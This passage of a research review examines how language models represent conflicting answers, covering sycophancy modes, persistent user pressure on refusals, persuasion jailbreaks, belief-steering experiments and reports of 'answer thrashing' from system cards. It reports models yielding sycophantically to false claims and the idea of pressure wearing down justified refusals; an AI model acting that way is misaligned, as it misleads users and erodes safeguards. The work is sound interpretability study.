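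Models without chat training were at least as easily swayed as chat-trained models in 10 of 12 comparisons. Training to please users therefore cannot be the only source of this behavior, and some of it may come from patterns in ordinary text.

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) propose that models have several modes of sycophancy. They tested Gemma-2-9B on 948 situations involving social pressure, with system prompts that made it agree out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. Another language model that read only the replies identified the condition about 58% of the time. Linear probes distinguished the modes perfectly from layer 14 onward.

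Flattery mainly shifted activations along the directions for seeking approval, while group pressure shifted them along the directions for warmth and conflict avoidance. The attention heads associated with the warmth mode were most active in emotional personal situations, but the mode's directions in the residual stream had their largest causal effect under group pressure.

This separation could partly reflect the wording of the system prompts. Without those prompts, probes still identified the modes with 96.7% accuracy, but in that test the situations differed between modes. Removing a mode's directions disrupted the model's output less than 7% as much as disabling the whole layer did, so the model did not depend on them. The paper's abstract describes distinct attention circuitry, but the detailed results show that the modes mostly share attention heads and that only warmth has specialized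 ones. Jain and colleagues did not test whether a correct answer remained active in any mode.

### Pressure on refusals

A user can press a model to abandon a refusal in much the same way. If the help desk apologizes instead of giving the command, the user might reply, "Are you sure? I only want to stop a program." Yielding here would correct a mistake, but if the request were harmful, the same pressure could make the model abandon a justified refusal.

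There is little evidence about whether the two kinds of yielding share a mechanism. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites an experiment in which training one model to respond consistently despite jailbreaks also made it more consistent under sycophantic pressure. A shared circuit could explain this, but so could a general improvement in ignoring irrelevant text. In the Qwen3.5 experiment described earlier, limiting sycophancy hardly increased refusals of direct harmful requests, which suggests the overlap is limited.

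Jailbreaks that use persuasion more closely resemble this kind of user pressure. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness detector still recognized most of them in Qwen2, so a model can still represent a request as harmful despite the persuasion. A persistent user might then weaken the pull toward refusing without changing the judgment of harm, or add a stronger pull toward complying.

None of these experiments tracked both the harmfulness and refusal signals from turn to turn while a user kept insisting. Such a study would need to measure both signals again at the end of each new message, because the harmfulness reading from the original request would stay the same whatever the user wrote later. Removing the refusal signal from runs in which the model gave in would then show whether that signal had still been making compliance less likely.

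## Whether models register their own conflicts

A help-desk model could have one pull toward giving the command and another toward apologizing without any part of the network representing that they disagree. Pulls of 4 and 3 give the same probabilities as pulls of 1 and 0 because the margin between them is the same, but only the first pair is in conflict. A conflict signal therefore has to carry different information from the margin. It should be strong when both pulls are strong and weak when either is missing, much like the size of the smaller pull, which is 3 in the first pair and 0 in the second. An MLP could compute something like this, but the model can choose a reply without it.

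The signal also has to arise while the model is doing the task. Gemma-4-31B could identify instruction conflicts almost perfectly when asked, but the question may have prompted the model to compare the instructions. The opposed attributions in Llama's instruction conflicts show that two instructions push one logit in opposite directions, but they don't show that any component detects the opposition.

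### Carrying a conflict over to the next item

People usually do better on a mismatched Stroop item if the previous item was also mismatched. Psychologists call this *conflict adaptation*, and one explanation is that the first conflict leads people to exert more control on the next item. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* tested 13 models for the same effect, using images that each contained two color words and asking the model to name both ink colors in order. Twelve of the models gave the correct second color a higher log probability when the first word was also mismatched. The exception, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, made no errors in any condition, so the task may have been too easy to show the effect.

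The study then examined features in InternVL 3.5 4B. Partly overlapping groups of features responded to the written word and to the ink, in both early and late layers. The word group had more features in the early layers, and the ink group had more in the late ones. The candidate conflict signal, the group that was more active when one mismatched word followed another, was in layers 24 and 25. Disabling this group also caused many more errors when the first word matched its ink.

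| Errors on a mismatched second word | Normal model | Conflict group disabled |
|---|---|---|
| First word matched its ink | 17.5% | 59.2% |
| First word did not match its ink | 2.5% | 20.8% |

These features clearly help with mismatched words, but they don't seem to explain most of the adaptation. If they carried the effect of the first conflict to the second word, disabling them should have made the two rows similar, but the difference in log odds only fell from 2.1 to 1.7.

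The features in the group may also be more active simply because an image contains more colors, not because of conflict. An image with two mismatched words contains four different colors, counting both words and inks, while an image with one match and one mismatch contains three.

A simpler explanation for the behavioral effect, acknowledged in the study, is that a conflict may clarify the task. If the first word is "red" in red ink, the answer "red" fits both reading the word and naming the ink, but if the ink is blue, the answer "blue" fits only naming the ink. The model's own first answer then works like an unambiguous example, and no part of the network has to register a conflict.

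### Tracking two answers through a chain of reasoning

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, followed conflicts over a longer stretch of text. A typical prompt contains the statement that the capital of France is New York, followed by a question about what the capital is. The model reasons freely before writing a final answer. The researchers call the model's internal representations of Paris and New York "beliefs", meaning representations of concepts that guide the response, whether or not the model treats them as true.

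To detect a belief, they used a method called *Patchscopes*, which has the model put its own activations into words. They took the activation at one layer and token of the reasoning and inserted it into a separate run, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". The model then continued the sentence. They repeated this for several insertion layers and checked whether any of the resulting texts named Paris. For activation *h* at layer ℓ and token *i*, and belief *b*, the score is

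$$\psi(h_i^{\ell}, b) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any of the texts names } b \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*Belief Dominance* is the average of this score over a passage *g* with |*g*| tokens and *L* layers:

$$\text{BD}(g,b) = \frac{1}{|g|\,L}\sum_i\sum_{\ell}\psi(h_i^{\ell}, b)$$

If 60% of the activations produce text naming Paris and 20% produce text naming New York, the scores are 0.6 and 0.2, and Paris leads by 0.4. The researchers used about a quarter of each model's layers, where the signal was clearest, and only tokens where they could decode at least one of the two answers.

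They varied the prompt in several ways, with 300 questions per version. The table gives the median lead of the true answer, so a negative number means the false answer was more dominant.

| Text added to the question | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Warning that the model's memory is unreliable | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Neutral mention of the false answer ("New York is a city") | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
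| False claim | −0.35 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| False claim, credited to an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| False claim, credited to *Encyclopedia Britannica* | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| False claim, with an instruction to trust the model's knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| False claim, with an instruction to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

A false claim had a much larger effect than a neutral mention of the same words, so the measure does not just detect which names appear in the prompt. The pattern was similar but weaker when Gemma and Llama had to decide which noun a pronoun referred to. The two candidate nouns are often closely related, which makes them harder to separate.

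The answer with the higher Belief Dominance matched the model's final answer in 90% of cases. The logit lens over the same layers predicted the final answer in 73.6% of cases, and counting how often each answer appeared in the written reasoning predicted it in 72.8%.

To test causation, the researchers strengthened the answer that the model had not chosen. They found a token where they could decode the rejected answer but not the chosen one at any layer. They then added that activation, *h*′, to the activations at every tenth token of the reasoning, keeping each vector's original length:

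$$h \leftarrow (h + \alpha h')\,\frac{\|h\|}{\|h + \alpha h'\|}$$

With α = 2, the margin between the answers' logits moved in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model, the task and which answer the researchers strengthened. Chance is 50%, and a case counted as a success even if the answer stayed the same. With a slightly larger α, the answer changed in 28% of cases. On the factual questions in Llama, the margin moved in the intended direction 79% of the time for the rejected answer, compared with 53% for random noise and 42% for an unrelated activation. When the researchers forced the model to repeat its original reasoning word for word, the answer still changed in 19% of cases.

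The intervention is strong. If *h* and *h*′ are perpendicular and equally long, *h*′ accounts for four fifths of the new vector's squared length. As with other steering, success does not show that the rejected answer had much pull before the intervention.

### Predicting the strength of a belief

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues next tested whether models have access to these internal states. They gave a model 30 example questions, each labeled 1, 2 or 3 according to how dominant one of the answers had been in the model's own earlier reasoning. In the prompt, they called the label a score of "the activation of your brain" without explaining what it measured. The model then had to label new questions.

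Gemma and Llama did slightly better than chance at choosing the right label on the factual questions. They were right 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. But the labels were not equally common, and the F1 scores in the paper imply that always choosing the most common label would have been right about 56% of the time in the most unbalanced case. Macro-F1 is a fairer measure because it gives the three labels equal weight. The models scored 0.40 to 0.46 on it, compared with about 0.3 for random guessing and at most 0.24 for always choosing the most common label.

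When the two models' labels differed, each model predicted its own better than the other's. Injecting an activation also changed the predictions, even though the text stayed the same. When the activation encoded the false answer, Gemma rated that answer as highly dominant 47% of the time, up from 17% without the injection. An unrelated activation had little effect.

The researchers acknowledge that this result doesn't require a separate monitoring process. The injection adds the concept of New York to the residual stream, and ordinary later layers could read the label from that. The test also covers only one answer at a time, so a model could report the strengths of Paris and New York accurately without representing that the two are incompatible.

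### Whether conflict changes how a model follows instructions

The same study tested more directly for a conflict signal. Let φ(*i*, *b*) be the share of layers at token *i* from which the researchers could decode belief *b*. The conflict score at that token is

$$c_i = \phi(i,b_1)\,\phi(i,b_2)\,\big(1 - |\phi(i,b_1) - \phi(i,b_2)|\big)$$

The score is high only if both beliefs are strong and about equal in strength. Shares of 0.8 and 0.8 give 0.64, while 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.06. The researchers averaged the score over each run's reasoning and compared the one-third of Llama's runs with the most conflict to the one-third with the least.

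| Llama's instruction in case of conflict | False answers, low conflict | False answers, high conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the user | 39% | 53% |
| Trust the model's own knowledge | 11% | 7% |

Llama followed both instructions more often when the conflict score was higher, and so did Qwen3-4B. No comparison was possible for Gemma because it always gave the user's answer when told to trust the user.

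The researchers then raised the conflict score in runs where Llama had answered "Paris" by injecting activations from the point where both answers were most strongly decodable together. This changed the answer in 10.3% of runs when the instruction was to trust the user and in 1.4% when it was to trust the model. Because the injection was the same in both cases, they conclude that steering alone cannot explain the difference. They also conclude that the model seems to track conflict and rely more on the instruction when conflict is high.

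This result could also arise if the competing pulls simply add together. An instruction to trust the user already favors New York, so runs that still end in "Paris" may do so by a small margin. An instruction to trust the model leaves a wider margin. The same push would therefore reverse more answers under the first instruction.

The size of the effect also fits this reading. In log odds, 10.3% and 1.4% differ by 2.1. Without any injection, the log odds under the two instructions already differed by 1.6 in the low-conflict runs and 2.7 in the high-conflict runs. The comparison is rough because the injection test used only runs that had ended in "Paris", but the instructions' ordinary effect seems large enough to explain the asymmetry.

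Without injection, conflict raised the rate of false answers under one instruction and lowered it under the other. This interaction was statistically significant (*p* = 0.039), and it was stronger when the researchers included only questions that fell in the same conflict group under both instructions. These results are harder to explain by addition, because adding a fixed amount to the log odds would move both rates in the same direction.

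This still may not come from an internal conflict signal. A low score can mean that either Paris or New York was weak, and the proportion of each could differ between the instructions. The score also depends on the reasoning that the model wrote. A high score might mark runs in which the model wrote that the user's claim contradicted what it had learned, and then applied the instruction for such cases. In those runs, the model would have registered the conflict by reading its own text.

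A better test would use two injections that move the margin by the same amount, one strengthening both answers and the other strengthening only New York. If the model monitors conflict, the first injection should make it follow the instruction more than the second does. If the effects just add, both should increase instruction-following equally.

### Both at once or by turns

Two answers can both have high Belief Dominance in a passage without coexisting, because they may alternate and never be active at the same time. Suppose Paris is decodable from every layer at half the tokens and New York from every layer at the other half. Both answers score 0.5, just as they would if both were decodable from half the layers at every token.

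The conflict score rules out some of this alternation because it compares the two answers at the same token. But it averages over layers, so the score could be 0.25 with Paris in only the lower half of the layers and New York in only the upper half, since each share would be 0.5. A score above 0.25 at a token requires the shares to add up to more than 1, so at least one layer must have encoded both answers.

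There is little direct evidence that a single activation contains both answers. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues decoded almost 10 million texts from activations, and 0.5% of them named both. This probably understates how often the activations contained both, because the prompt is worded to elicit a description of one thing and the total includes texts that named neither. Two texts decoded from the same activation can also name different answers.

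Other results suggest that the answers often alternate. Prompts that strengthened one answer generally weakened the other. The steering experiment also depended on finding tokens where only the rejected answer was decodable. When Llama or Gemma resisted a false claim, the false answer was strongly encoded during the reasoning in 64% of cases, but it left no trace in the logits just before the final answer. In many runs, the losing answer therefore seems to fade rather than stay active until it is outweighed at the end. Some of these readings may only reflect the last name the model wrote.

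### Answer thrashing

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports on pre-release tests of the model, describes *answer thrashing*, in which the model's text goes back and forth between two answers to a problem. Anthropic observed this during training but not in ordinary trial use.

In the published example, the model had to find the area of a triangle. The correct answer was 24, but the answer key used in training was wrong, so the model had received more reward for 48. The model repeatedly calculated 24 and then wrote 48. It wrote, "I keep writing 48 by accident", and later that a demon must have possessed it. Its final solution derived 24 in one line and gave 48 as the answer in the next.

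Anthropic examined the activations behind this transcript. An attribution graph, which traces an output back to the features that contributed to it, linked the answer to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem. Researchers also used an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's activations in words. Its explanation of the activations at a token in the problem statement was that "the standard answer is 48". The pull toward 48 therefore seems to come from a memorized answer, and the pull toward 24 from the calculation.

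The text can alternate between 24 and 48 even if the pulls toward them stay constant. If the logit for 48 stays 0.5 above the logit for 24, the model writes 48 about 62% of the time and 24 about 38%, so sampling alone can cause the switching. The balance may also depend on the preceding words, with a line of arithmetic favoring 24 and "The answer is" favoring 48. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to measure both pulls just before each number. Steady readings for both would indicate coexistence, while readings that rise and fall in turn would indicate alternation. The card's analysis covers the source of 48 but does not track a pull toward 24.

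The written answers may also add to the conflict. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), researchers gave models correct solutions to math problems but replaced the final sentence with a wrong answer. On 200 problems, Phi-3-mini was right 33% of the time with the original solutions. With the altered ones, it was never right and gave the stated wrong answer 47% of the time. Each "48" in the triangle transcript could similarly have increased the pull toward writing it again.

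Thrashing is distinctive because the model comments on the contradiction. But both numbers are in its text, so it could detect the mismatch by reading what it had written. The comment therefore does not show that the network represented the disagreement between the pulls before it wrote the wrong number.

### Later observations of thrashing

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that the company gave to a small group of partners in April, reports thrashing in about 0.01% of training transcripts. This was around 70% less often than in Opus 4.6, which implies a rate of roughly 0.03% for that model. Mythos Preview usually recovered, but sometimes it returned an empty answer.

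The card also revises the explanation for thrashing, which Anthropic now attributes more broadly to memorized sequences. Wrong answer keys don't explain every case, because the model also got stuck on other things, such as variable names in code. In one example, it tried to write "UseDefaultIfEmpty" and kept producing "UseFieldNameByDefault".

Two later reports describe similar behavior with other causes. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, early prototypes of a safeguard that altered the running model led to repeated reasoning failures that resembled thrashing. The version Anthropic launched did not increase apparent distress and has since been replaced. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 counts training transcripts in which a model commits to an answer and changes it at least ten times. Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate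 of the models measured. This count covers more than thrashing, since a model can also keep changing its answer because a problem is hard, even when no memorized answer conflicts with its reasoning.

### Emotion features and claims about experience

During thrashing in Opus 4.6, researchers found active features related to panic and anxiety, admitting mistakes, and, in some cases, frustration. None of these features is specific to conflict. The panic feature was also active in many long chains of reasoning that expressed no distress, and the frustration feature was active when the model was stuck on a difficult integral.

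For Mythos Preview, Anthropic averaged activations over 40 examples of thrashing. Representations of negative emotions, such as "stubborn" and "outraged", rose sharply when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while it thrashed and returned to normal when it recovered. Representations of "calm" and "content" showed the opposite pattern. The timing suggests that these changes were a response to the written mistake. In the triangle example, a signal of disagreement between the pulls could have appeared before the model wrote any answer, because the pull toward 48 was present from the problem statement.

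These measurements do not settle whether the model experiences anything. In an interview, Opus 4.6 described thrashing as "a candidate for genuinely bad experience", because something outside its reasoning overrides what it has worked out. The emotion representations give this description some support, since they track the episode inside the model, not just in the words it outputs.

On the other hand, a network trained on human writing needs representations of frustration to predict frustrated text, whether or not it feels anything. The model's own statements are also weak evidence. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's expressions of uncertainty about its experiences often traced back to training data on that subject. The company says it is uncertain whether the concept of welfare applies to its models but considers it possible. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, who chose their tests from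 a list of proposed indicators of consciousness, say that meeting such an indicator would not prove a model is conscious.
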